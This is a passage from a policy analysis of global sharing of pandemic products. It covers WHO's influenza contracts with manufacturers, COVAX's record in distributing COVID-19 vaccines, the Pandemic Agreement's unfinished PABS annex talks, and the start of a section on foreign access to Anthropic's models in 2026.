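By 2026 WHO had signed more than 100 SMTA2s and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. It had also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Few of the contracts are with manufacturers. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* breaks down a slightly earlier total of 93. Fifteen were with makers of vaccines or antivirals and two with makers of diagnostics. The other 76 were with universities and research institutions, 29 of which had offered some benefit, mostly training.

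The 15 manufacturers matter far more. In September 2009, WHO forecast that companies would produce 3 billion doses in a year. At that output, 11% would be 330 million doses, compared with the 78 million WHO delivered in the 2009 pandemic.

The companies have paid fairly reliably. WHO had collected $350 million by 2026. If the full contribution of $28 million was due every year from 2012, the first full year after the framework's adoption, to 2025, the companies owed $392 million and paid about 89% of it. This percentage is rough because the amount collected and the starting date are both approximate.

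The money has supported laboratories, surveillance, the regulation of medicines and other work in 86 countries. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health, but accepts that its funds are limited and can only supplement other sources.

Drug companies are also among the main targets of the Cali Fund, which has collected almost nothing. Influenza contributions have probably fared better because vaccine makers depend on WHO's network for new strains, which gives them a continuing reason to keep the system running (a high *V*), and because $28 million is a small sum to split across an industry. Donors to the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund pay reliably for much the same reasons.

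### Vaccine deliveries remain untested

No influenza pandemic has occurred since governments adopted the framework, so no company has yet had to hand over a share of its pandemic vaccine. COVID-19 did not trigger the contracts, because they cover only influenza. The companies' good record of paying $28 million a year is weak evidence that they would deliver hundreds of millions of doses while other customers were demanding them.

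Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, found the framework and its contracts better at securing viruses than benefits. Companies get virus samples now but owe vaccine only in a pandemic. The country that supplied the virus has no contract with the company, so it would have to rely on WHO to enforce the company's commitments. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* adds that WHO's bargaining power as an intermediary may be weaker than negotiators expected.

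Many of the contracts also have confidential terms. Morich and colleagues report that some contracts define *force majeure*, an event that releases a party from its obligations, to include pandemic influenza. A company with such a clause could argue that the pandemic had excused it from delivering pandemic vaccine. This is the contracts' most serious flaw, but WHO could fix it by renegotiating, since it reviews its agreements with manufacturers at least every four years. Strobeyko wants negotiators to rule out the same excuse in a wider system for other pathogens. Governments were still discussing that system in October 2026, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

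Enforcement would be slow even without that clause. Some contracts provide for arbitration, and others for non-binding conciliation first. Strobeyko thinks it unrealistic to expect WHO to routinely take well-resourced companies to arbitration. An award two years later would be of little use to people who had needed the vaccine during the pandemic. WHO could threaten to cut off a company's access to future viruses. Losing access would hurt the company more than arbitration would, but it might also reduce the world's supply of vaccine.

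### Export bans

A company may be unable to keep its promise even if it wants to. WHO signed the contracts with manufacturers, but the governments of the countries where the factories are have not signed them. If one of those governments banned exports, the company would have to break either its contract or the law.

Events in 2009 suggest this worry is realistic. Australia told its vaccine manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States, which was a paying customer and a close ally. Canada chose a domestic supplier because it feared that other governments would restrict exports in a shortage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, donor countries began giving large amounts of vaccine only once they had largely met their own demand, according to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*.

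Under the framework, however, a government gives up only a fraction of its vaccine. If a country gets 90% of a factory's output instead of 100%, an 18-week vaccination campaign takes 20 weeks. Many governments could probably accept that delay in a mild pandemic. In a severe one, each week of delay could mean thousands more deaths at home, which ministers would find much harder to defend. Fidler expected rich countries to value their freedom of action most in a severe pandemic, and the framework's adoption in 2011 did not test that prediction.

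WHO has some protection because its suppliers are spread out. They include five multinational companies and the largest manufacturer in the developing world, so an export ban by one government would stop only part of the promised 11%. But several governments might impose bans at once, each to avoid being left short. The licences on the menu would protect supply better than this spread of suppliers if they led to factories in countries that now depend on imports, and if those factories were working before a pandemic began.

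### The American withdrawal from WHO

The United States left WHO in January 2026. American manufacturers that signed the contracts are still bound by them, but the US government now has less of a stake in WHO's system, and so less to lose by keeping vaccine at home.

The United States is also building a separate supply of viruses. By January 2026 it had made 15 agreements with developing countries, offering aid and commercial deals in exchange for pathogen samples and outbreak data, according to Morich and colleagues. A company has to sign an SMTA2 only if it receives material from a laboratory in WHO's network, so one that obtained a virus through an American agreement might owe WHO nothing. If companies could get enough samples this way, they would have less reason to sign new contracts or keep paying the partnership contribution.

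Some experts worry that these deals will make countries dependent on the United States and less free to share data with others. The deals still appeal to suppliers because aid that arrives this year is worth more to a health ministry than vaccine that may never come. Indonesia's experience also showed how little a single country could get by holding out for vaccine.

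## COVAX and the sharing of COVID-19 vaccines

WHO's contracts with vaccine makers covered only influenza, so when a coronavirus caused the next pandemic, no company owed poor countries a share of its vaccine. WHO and its partners had to devise a way to share vaccines while the virus spread. In April 2020 they launched COVAX (COVID-19 Vaccines Global Access). WHO's partners were Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which ran COVAX's purchasing arm; the UN children's agency UNICEF; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research.

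COVAX's designers wanted to avoid a repeat of the late vaccine donations of 2009. COVAX would buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together and divide the doses in proportion to population. Its main target was to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned from the consultancy Itad.

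COVAX could meet its target only if companies honoured their contracts, governments allowed exports and donors paid. It did not control a supply of vaccines as a manufacturer or a government with a stockpile did.

### The plan for a global pool

COVAX had 193 participants. The richer ones, called self-financing participants, would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC). The name came from an earlier scheme that guaranteed a market to any company that developed a suitable pneumococcal vaccine. The COVAX version gave manufacturers no such guarantee and became mainly a way of raising money.

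Gavi would use the pooled money to sign advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a stated number of doses if a vaccine wins approval. It planned to sign them with many companies, because in mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. If each candidate had a 25% chance of success, independent of the others, ordering from ten companies instead of one would raise the chance of getting at least one working vaccine from 25% to 94%. COVAX offered rich countries this insurance, and their orders would give Gavi more bargaining power on behalf of everyone.

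WHO wrote the rules for dividing the doses. COVAX would offer every country enough doses to vaccinate 20% of its people, roughly those most at risk, before any country received more.

The plan also made a concession to rich members by letting some of them order vaccine for up to half of their populations. Cooper and colleagues report that this kept several influential donors in the scheme, and that many people considered it unfair.

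### Rich countries buy for themselves

By the time COVAX's design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had indicated that they would not buy vaccines through it. Many other rich countries joined but also made their own deals. The designers had expected some separate buying, but not so much or so soon.

In August 2020 COVAX had a contract with one manufacturer, while the US government had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if their vaccines succeeded. By March 2021 the United States had secured at least 1.2 billion doses. Britain ordered more than five doses for every resident.

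Ordering from several companies was a sensible precaution for any one government, and it provided the same insurance as COVAX without the obligation to share. But these orders tied up much of the vaccine that companies could make in early 2021 and left Gavi with a smaller pool and less bargaining power. Countries that grew tired of waiting for COVAX then bought elsewhere, which weakened the pool further.

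The difference in price probably made things worse. COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. A company short of doses could therefore earn about three times as much per dose by supplying rich countries first. Many of the people whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed that companies had put COVAX behind other customers. The evidence doesn't prove this, because no company admitted it, and manufacturing problems and slow agreements on legal liability also delayed deliveries.

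### The Serum Institute and India's export halt

COVAX relied most on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer and a long-standing Gavi supplier. The institute had a licence to make AstraZeneca's vaccine and planned to make Novavax's. By the end of September 2020 Gavi had ordered 200 million doses at $3 each and agreed to pay half the price, $300 million, in advance. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation took on the financial risk. The institute was to spend the advance on new capacity to produce vaccines for the countries whose doses donors were paying for.

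COVAX began deliveries quickly, whereas poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020. COVAX supplied doses to India in January 2021, and its first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February, 11 weeks after that first vaccination. Six weeks later, it had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries.

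The Serum Institute was due to provide 64% of the doses that COVAX allocated for the first five months of 2021, AstraZeneca another 30% and Pfizer 6%. In April, during a deadly second wave of infections, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. Little of the institute's output reached COVAX members outside India until late in the year.

The capacity that Gavi had helped pay for went to India's vaccination programme. By October the institute had supplied that programme with about 867 million doses, nearly five times the 180 million that COVAX had committed to India. India was one of the 92 economies in the donor-funded group, so the money still bought vaccine for people COVAX was meant to help. But people in Africa and elsewhere who were relying on the same factory had to wait.

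In terms of the credibility condition, India's second wave sharply raised its gain from withholding vaccines, and COVAX had few ways to penalise it. Gavi had a supply contract with the Serum Institute of India but no such agreement with the Indian government, which could block exports. WHO's influenza contracts are also with manufacturers rather than with the governments that could block exports.

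Cooper and colleagues think relying on the Serum Institute was reasonable at the time, because it is not clear that anyone else could have offered similar volumes in early 2021. But some people had warned of the risk of an export ban, and UNICEF had already had trouble getting protective equipment out of India.

### The rest of 2021

Gavi looked for other suppliers and signed agreements with Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson in May, and with the Chinese companies Clover, Sinovac and Sinopharm in June and July. These agreements did not fill the gap. Some of the vaccines still lacked WHO's approval for emergency use, and Moderna agreed to supply only small amounts that year.

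COVAX had been sending countries delivery forecasts with indicative ranges for the number of doses each might get. The forecasts carried caveats and were not binding, but countries came to expect the doses and judged COVAX by whether they arrived. COVAX later stopped giving the ranges. Officials in Vietnam told the evaluators that between March and August they did not know when doses would arrive, how many they would get or which vaccine it would be. By the middle of the year it was increasingly clear that COVAX would fall far short of 2 billion doses.

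Donations then became a major source of supply. France and other countries promised doses in the spring, and the G7 group of large, rich democracies later made a commitment too. In June the United States arranged for Pfizer to make 500 million doses for COVAX, rather than drawing on surplus American stocks, and in September it doubled the number to 1 billion. The US government bought and donated some of these doses, and COVAX paid for others under the terms of the American deal. The figure of 1 billion therefore overstates the donation, but the deal gave COVAX a large and fairly predictable supply that it had been unable to negotiate alone.

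Deliveries rose slowly from July and then rapidly from October. By the end of the year COVAX had delivered 957 million doses to 145 countries. The table compares the evaluators' figures with the targets.

| Recipients | Target for 2021 | Delivered by end of 2021 | Delivered as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded (AMC) countries | 950m | 833m | 88% |
| Self-financing participants | 950m | About 110m | 12% |
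| All, including a reserve for humanitarian emergencies | 2,000m | 957m | 48% |

About four-fifths of the shortfall was in doses for self-financing countries, many of which had bought vaccine elsewhere. The 48% figure therefore understates COVAX's record in poor countries, but the 88% figure overstates it, because most of those doses arrived in the last months of the year, when they were of little benefit to health workers who had needed protection in May.

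The humanitarian reserve did worst. COVAX intended it to supply 50 million doses by the end of 2021 to people whom government programmes did not reach, such as refugees. Manufacturers wanted someone else to accept legal liability, which aid agencies could not do, and the waivers the agencies needed came slowly. By the end of 2023 the reserve had delivered about 2.5 million doses, for refugees and displaced people in Iran and Uganda.

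### Donations with conditions and short expiry dates

COVAX's designers had deliberately left donations out of the plan, so in 2021 Gavi had to write procedures for handling them as the offers came in. Each donation needed an agreement between Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer on liability and other matters. The receiving country also had to approve the vaccine and be able to store it. By the end of 2021 donors had given COVAX more than 900 million doses, but only about 470 million had arrived.

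Some of the donated doses had little shelf life left. COVAX had hoped to give countries three months between allocation and delivery so that they could plan, but donors often offered small batches at short notice. Some countries refused the doses, and others accepted them but could not use them all in time. Short shelf lives were especially hard to manage in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where vaccine could take days to reach a province and was then almost impossible to send anywhere else. Some vaccine that COVAX had bought also arrived close to expiry, so donors were not responsible for every wasted dose.

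Many donors specified which countries or regions should receive their vaccine. This let them use the doses for diplomacy, and they could also count the cost as foreign aid. COVAX had to decide whether to adjust its other deliveries to compensate. Some people involved told the evaluators that for much of 2021 COVAX would "not be the one to say no" to a donation, even on poor terms, and that staff felt pressure to persuade countries to accept the doses. Others at COVAX disputed this.

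### From shortage to surplus

By early 2022 COVAX had secured access to as many as 4 billion doses of ten vaccines, but demand was falling. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which Gavi commissioned with the other COVAX partners, reports that Gavi persuaded manufacturers to reduce its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. Gavi had to cancel more doses because it was still accepting donations, partly to stay on good terms with donors and partly to keep the donated doses from being wasted elsewhere. Even so, 9% of COVAX's vaccine went to waste before reaching any country, a figure that excludes doses that expired in national stores.

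WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023. Gavi (2023) told its board that demand for vaccines had fallen because this had made people less worried about the disease, WHO's experts had revised their advice on whom to vaccinate, and countries were moving from mass campaigns to routine services. COVAX closed on 31 December 2023.

COVAX delivered 1.98 billion doses to 146 countries, coming within about 1% of its original target, but two years late. Gavi's *COVAX data brief* (2023) divides the total into 1,055 million purchased doses and 926 million donated doses. Nearly half of the donated doses arrived after 2021, when many countries had trouble using the doses they already had.

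### Estimates of the lives lost

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths across 185 countries and territories in their first year (95% credible interval 19.1 to 20.4 million). Only about 180,000 of the averted deaths were in low-income countries. The researchers adjusted a model of the pandemic until it reproduced each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines and compared the results.

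The team then modelled higher vaccination in countries that had missed the targets. If every low-income country had fully vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths there than they did (42% to 49%), or about 81,000 more. Meeting WHO's 40% target would have averted 111% more than the actual number (105% to 118%), or about 200,000 more.

The uncertainty is much wider than those intervals, because many deaths in poor countries go unrecorded. The figures above rely on excess mortality, the number of deaths beyond those expected in a normal year, and much of that is also estimated. When the team used official COVID-19 deaths instead, the estimate of deaths averted in low-income countries fell from 180,000 to about 20,000. The model also assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, so it probably overstates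 the number of lives saved.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) kept the world's vaccine supply fixed and redistributed it among 152 countries. If every country had been able to vaccinate the same proportion of its people from the start, 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021, a reduction of about 13%. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income ones, but risen by 22% in high-income countries.

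That 22% helps explain why ministers in rich countries did not share vaccines equally. The estimate assumes that they would have lifted restrictions just as quickly with less vaccine. If they had kept restrictions for longer to compensate, the modelled death rate is 84 per 100,000 people worldwide instead of 133, a much larger reduction in deaths. But this result depends on a guess about how people would have behaved, and longer restrictions also cause harm.

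Moore and colleagues also tested what would happen if rich countries vaccinated some of their own people before sharing. Most of the benefit of sharing disappeared if they first offered two doses to everyone over 40, because by then the virus had spread widely in poorer countries. Sharing did far more good if it began once they had offered two doses to everyone over 65. A promise to start at that point would have been easier to keep than one to share equally from the first day, because the people at greatest risk at home would already have been vaccinated.

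RTI International also cites an estimate by Wells and Galvani that 156,900 more deaths would have been averted if every country had received enough vaccine for 20% of its people before any received more. With a threshold of 40%, the figure was 599,300. Estimates of the deaths that sharing would have averted range from tens of thousands to more than a million, mainly because the researchers assumed different amounts of sharing.

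### Three explanations for the shortfall

One explanation is that COVAX had too little money early on. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion to the fund for poorer countries, but only $400 million had arrived, enough for 133 million doses at the Serum Institute's price. Gavi's rules required it to have the money before making a binding order, and its audit committee at first refused to let it use other funds until the pledged money arrived. Gavi instead signed non-binding agreements with some companies, and only some of these became contracts.

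However, some senior insiders told Cooper and colleagues that a lack of cash had never delayed a finished deal, though others disagreed. COVAX did not reach agreements with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson until months after it had substantial funds. Even with more money in late 2020, COVAX would have been bidding against rich countries for the same limited output, unless it had paid for new factories. The fund had received $8.2 billion by the end of 2021, but COVAX was short of vaccine for most of that year.

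National hoarding and export controls explain more. Rich countries had reserved much of the early supply before COVAX could sign most of its contracts, and India then stopped exports from COVAX's main supplier. The timing supports this explanation, because COVAX's supply collapsed when those exports stopped and partly recovered when rich countries had doses to spare. Many people also believe that the United States held up production elsewhere by restricting exports of materials that vaccine makers needed.

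COVAX's own design made it more vulnerable. Cooper and colleagues criticise its optimism about how rich countries and companies would behave, which is hard to excuse after 2009. Most of its contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, although it may not have had the bargaining power to get them. The EU, a far larger customer, took AstraZeneca to court over late deliveries. COVAX also did little to help companies in poorer countries make vaccines, apart from its deal with the Serum Institute. Brazil spent about $350 million on arrangements to make two foreign vaccines itself, and got 55% of its doses that way and 3% from COVAX. But few countries had the factories or money to do the same, and even in Brazil it took time.

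COVAX's allocation rules wasted some of the scarce vaccine. Until September 2021, COVAX largely ignored the doses countries had obtained elsewhere. It allocated Britain 270,000 doses for April to June, although in February about 20% of people there had already had a first dose. Many low-income countries were still below 10% at the end of the year. COVAX could not simply drop the members who had paid, because it had legal obligations to them, but it had accepted those obligations when it let rich countries buy through the pool.

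Of the three, hoarding and export controls seem the most important, because they removed far more vaccine than better rules could have saved. The design comes next, because better planning could have spread orders across more countries and prepared for donations, though it could not have made India export during its second wave. Cooper and colleagues recommend that any future scheme assume from the outset that rich countries will put their own people first. The evaluators were not fully independent, since Gavi commissioned both studies and Itad contributed to both. But the first study was critical of Gavi on many points, and Gavi still called it a "generally balanced critique".

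### Whether poor countries would have done worse without it

COVAX's defenders argue that its failure to reach an ambitious target matters less than how much more vaccine poor countries received than they would have without it. Low-income countries got 79% of their vaccine from COVAX in 2021. Over its whole life, the scheme delivered 0.45 doses per person to these countries, compared with 0.15 from all other sources. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a paper on how fairly countries shared the early supply, reports that 66% of the doses that had reached WHO's African region by June 2022 came through COVAX. In modelling commissioned by Gavi, Imperial College London estimated that COVAX's vaccines had averted 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022.

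These figures do not show what would have happened without COVAX. Donors would probably have given some of the same doses directly, as they did with about 30% of donated vaccine in 2021, and some governments would have bought their own doses sooner. But the poorest countries had little money and few contacts with manufacturers, so they probably could not have replaced most of what COVAX sent. COVAX also delivered about 12 times as many doses in its first year as WHO did in its whole effort for the 2009 pandemic.

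A different objection is that people in many poor countries did not want the vaccine, so more of it would not have helped much. By the end of 2021, COVAX had sent low-income countries enough vaccine to give 22% of their people a first dose, but only 9% had received one from any source. Misinformation and doubts about particular vaccines reduced demand, and many countries also lacked cold storage and staff. Gavi approved $775 million for delivery in June 2021, but countries could access only a small part of it by the end of the year.

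Weak demand explains much of the low coverage in 2022 and 2023, when vaccine was plentiful, but little of the shortage in the first half of 2021, when countries were asking for doses that COVAX did not have. The gap between 22% and 9% is also partly due to how recently much of the vaccine had arrived. Demand could change over time. A 2023 letter to partners on TechNet-21, a network for immunisation staff, reported that coverage had risen from 3% to 29% in 34 countries that had fallen far behind and then received extra help. In Senegal, officials said that COVAX's vaccine arrived after public interest had faded, so the delay probably contributed to the weak demand.

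## The Pandemic Agreement's attempt to fix shares in advance

COVAX had to compete for vaccine that rich countries were already ordering. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to settle the shares before the next pandemic. Much of the treaty leaves governments free to decide how much to do, but Article 12 is more specific. It sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, in which countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers would give WHO part of the resulting products.

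The assembly adopted the agreement without the rules for this system. Negotiators had left the definitions, terms of access and other details to an annex, and the resolution published by WHO (2025) gave a working group a year to write it. Under Article 31, countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. The agreement would then take effect 30 days after 60 countries ratified it.

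This order stops governments from securing fast access to viruses before they agree on how to share the benefits. According to The Peninsula, developing countries had worried that they would hand over pathogens and then be cut off from the vaccines, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But this order also means that a dispute over one article holds up the whole treaty. If a pandemic comes first, the resolution only urges governments to act "on a voluntary basis".

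### Twenty per cent, or ten

Article 12 requires each participating manufacturer to sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the company would supply WHO with a share of the vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen as it makes them, with a target of 20% of production. It must donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for WHO to buy at affordable prices.

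For a company producing 100 million doses a month, the target is 20 million doses a month for WHO, at least 10 million of them free. WHO would get 120 million doses over six months. If the company's home government instead took the first 400 million doses and allowed sharing only after that, WHO would get nothing for four months. With the real-time share, WHO would have 80 million doses by then, and the home government would receive its 400 million after five months instead of four.

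Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine prices, $20.85 a dose for rich countries and $6.75 for COVAX, give a rough idea of what this would cost the company. If the company could sell every dose at the higher price, donating 10 million would cost it about $209 million a month in lost revenue, and selling another 10 million at the lower price would cost it $141 million. Together that is about 17% of its potential revenue. The real loss would probably be smaller, because few companies could sell 100 million doses a month at the higher price.

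Only the donated 10% is a firm commitment. The text published by WHO allows "flexibility" over the remainder, depending on each manufacturer's nature and capacity. Article 12 also does not define an affordable price. A company that donated 10 million doses and reserved another 2 million could probably argue that it had complied. Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, made a similar criticism before the assembly adopted the text. WHO would also need money to buy the reserved doses.

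The agreement leaves the definition of a "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If participants made only half of the world's vaccine, 20% of their output would be 10% of the total. *Europe continues to defy emerging consensus on PABS*, a report for Third World Network by Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2025), describes the dispute over the definition. Developed countries wanted to include only companies that make the products, while developing countries also wanted to include those that develop them, because developers often own the patents and can start manufacturing at any time.

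Even a firm 10% would improve on the influenza contracts, which let each company choose its commitments from a list of options. A fixed share was one of developing countries' main requests, according to Morich and colleagues, and negotiators agreed to it in April 2025.

### The missed deadline

The working group started in July 2025 and was due to deliver the annex to the assembly in May 2026. A session in March and a resumed session that finished on 1 May both ended without agreement. On 22 May the assembly gave the negotiators up to another year. It also told them to produce "legally binding contracts", a priority for developing countries, as Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for Germany's Konrad Adenauer foundation.

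In September, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told a United Nations meeting that his one request was to "get PABS done", according to Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026). The ninth round of talks, from 2 to 13 November, ended without an agreement, though one co-chair, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. The countries planned further rounds for January, February and March, and aimed to finish by the assembly in May 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

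Consensus slows the talks because a few countries can hold up a text that most accept. Ramakrishnan and Rodrigues (2026) report in *Developing countries insist PABS must uphold Article 12 and ABS principles* that in July 2026 Colombia proposed adopting the annex by vote, but the EU opposed this and the idea lacked broad support. The talks have made more progress than the draft suggests. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute writes in Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* that almost none of the text had unanimous approval in May, but that delegates had settled some technical questions and begun to offer compromises.

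### Whether users must sign before they get the pathogen

Two overlapping blocs lead the developing countries. The African Group includes the 47 members of WHO's African region, and several other countries often join its statements. The Group for Equity has 33 members, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Both want every user to accept binding terms, including a duty to share benefits, before receiving a sample or a sequence. In December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts for this purpose.

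Countries that supply pathogen materials and data have most of their bargaining power before they hand anything over, as does a country that supplies plants to a cosmetics company. Namibia told the July session that "Goodwill is not a legal guarantee". Under the African Group's "federated model", materials and data would stay with national or regional institutions. A manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO to get access, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

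The EU accepts binding contracts with manufacturers, but it doesn't want the full obligations to apply to everyone from the earliest stages of research. Buder reports that the EU thinks rigid rules could slow research, burden small companies, and encourage scientists and businesses to get pathogens elsewhere. The EU's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules. According to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, the EU's approach in December 2025 would have let manufacturers receive pathogens before signing anything.

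The African Group replied that signing contracts is a normal part of a scientist's work. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026) point out in *EU Backtracks on Pandemic Agreement commitments, Ignores Evidence & Precedents* that users of the Plant Treaty have concluded more than 117,000 standard contracts, most of them signed by public institutions. This is good evidence that contracts need not stop research. But a delay of a few days matters less for seeds than for a new virus, and the Plant Treaty's contracts have brought in very little money.

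Manufacturers have no vote in the talks, but their interests seem closer to the European position. A company that signs late can wait to see whether it has a successful product before promising a share of it, and one that can refuse to sign has more bargaining power. Ramakrishnan and Rodrigues suspect that the EU is mainly protecting the pharmaceutical industry. The EU says it wants terms that support innovation and attract many companies. Wanting many companies to join is reasonable whatever the motive, since a system with few manufacturers would have little vaccine to distribute. Uniform contracts could also help companies that are willing to share, by making their competitors bear the same cost.

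Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that access to pathogens is unreliable leverage, no matter how early users have to sign, because companies can often get the same pathogen from another source, as they could in the 2009 pandemic. Love would instead enforce sharing when governments authorise and buy the products. The working group's officers had suggested a similar approach in December 2025, with obligations for users seeking marketing approval, public contracts or public funding.

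This would increase the penalty *P*, because a company that refused to share could lose sales. But the most valuable markets are in rich countries, and in a pandemic, a threat by their governments to keep a vaccine from their own citizens would be hard to believe. The condition would be more credible if governments attached it to research grants and advance orders, before there was any vaccine to withhold.

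Pakistan told the November session that access contracts still matter when a pathogen is available from other sources, because finding it somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. By then the two sides were closer than a year earlier. In July they had broadly agreed that laboratories should not send samples outside WHO's network without a contract. They still disagreed about whether that contract should include a duty to share benefits.

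### What companies owe outside a pandemic

The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency, which should be rare. WHO more often declares a public health emergency of international concern, a lower level of alert, as it did for the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in central Africa. For these emergencies, Article 12 requires benefit-sharing provisions "including options regarding access" to vaccines, treatments and tests, but sets no percentage.

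European states and their allies argued in February 2026 that the word "options" ruled out mandatory shares. Developing countries disagreed, and negotiators told Ramakrishnan and Shashikant that WHO's own staff had read it as "not only options". The Central African Republic wanted companies to set aside part of their production for such emergencies and for preventing them. By July the delegations supported a mandatory minimum share, with a further amount to be negotiated, but had not agreed which emergencies would count.

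This concession would make the larger promise easier to believe. A company that delivered during regional outbreaks every few years would build a record, and WHO could discover problems with its contracts before a pandemic. The concession would also give poor countries a reason to keep sharing pathogens in the meantime, which raises *V*. In September some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a regional emergency, without committing to share products during one. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that countries would not accept a duty to share pathogens on those terms.

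Some governments want companies' payments to cover only the cost of running the system, while others want them to rise with product revenue. The African Group also wants companies to grant licences to other manufacturers, but Article 12 lists licences among the "options", and the agreement elsewhere describes technology transfer as something the parties undertake willingly.

### Whether databases must identify users

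A company that can download a sequence anonymously never has to sign a contract. The African Group and the Group for Equity therefore want databases recognised by WHO to register their users and make them accept a binding agreement. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, argued in July that nobody can enforce obligations against anonymous users and that anonymity creates safety and security risks.

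Norway and Germany have defended anonymous access. Some scientists argue that registration makes it harder for computers to exchange data automatically. Germany, Norway and Switzerland suggested attaching a permanent identifier to each sequence and searching patents to find products based on it. This could help show where a product came from, but it would not oblige the company that made it to share anything.

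Databases already follow different rules. GISAID, a leading source of coronavirus sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic, requires users to accept an access agreement, so registration can work on a large scale. In 2026 researchers based in Switzerland posted a hantavirus sequence on the database Pathoplexus without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers restricted the use of their Ebola sequences on the same site. A compromise would respect these differences by letting each country choose between open and registered databases, but a company could still avoid signing if an open database had a similar sequence.

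### What happens if a government bans exports

As with the influenza contracts, the country where the factory is located could ban exports. WHO would then be entitled to 20 million doses a month that the company could not legally ship.

The agreement contains little to prevent this. Article 12 calls for the system to "facilitate the manufacture and export" of the products. In Article 14, governments recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", but they do not promise to exempt WHO's share from an export ban. India could have described its 2021 halt, which cut off much of COVAX's supply, as temporary and proportionate.

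The agreement also imposes no clear penalty. The body meant to support its implementation will be "non-punitive" and can only make non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing. The withdrawal rules are somewhat stronger. A country has to wait two years after joining and then give a year's notice, so it could not legally leave in the first weeks of a pandemic to escape its obligations.

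Explicitly exempting WHO's share from export bans would close much of this gap on paper, though a government under enough pressure might still ignore the exemption. Both sides may find export bans awkward to discuss. The Group for Equity speaks for many countries that went short of vaccine in 2021, but it also includes India and China, which are large vaccine producers.

### How much to read into the delay

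In June 2026, WHO's *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (allAfrica, 2026) described the adoption of the agreement as the first part of a promise kept. That is generous, since the agreement had not yet secured any vaccine. But the missed deadline is not a broken promise to share vaccine either, because the contracts do not exist and no pandemic has tested what companies or governments would do under them.

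Slow bargaining over the annex is very different from breaking its terms in a crisis. The length of the talks suggests that governments expect the annex to matter, because they would have less reason to argue over its wording if they expected to ignore it. It may also mean that some want to remain free to withhold vaccine. The delay is not unusually long, since the influenza framework took four years from the resolution that began the negotiations to its adoption.

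Delay probably hurts recipients more than holders. Researchers in Africa have continued to publish sequences during outbreaks, while poor countries have gained no guaranteed share of vaccine for anything except influenza. By late April 2026 the United States had signed nearly three dozen of its bilateral deals for pathogen samples. Moon warns that such deals can weaken a multilateral system. Countries that have agreed to send their samples to the United States will also have less to bargain with in Geneva.

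## Foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026

No vaccines have yet been shared under the Pandemic Agreement, but foreigners were already using some of the world's strongest AI models when the US government cut off their access in June 2026. The models belonged to Anthropic, an American company that can stop serving any customer immediately because its customers use its AI over the internet and never receive a copy. This case is small and recent, and it differs from the earlier ones in ways that limit what we can conclude from it.

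### Who got Mythos Preview

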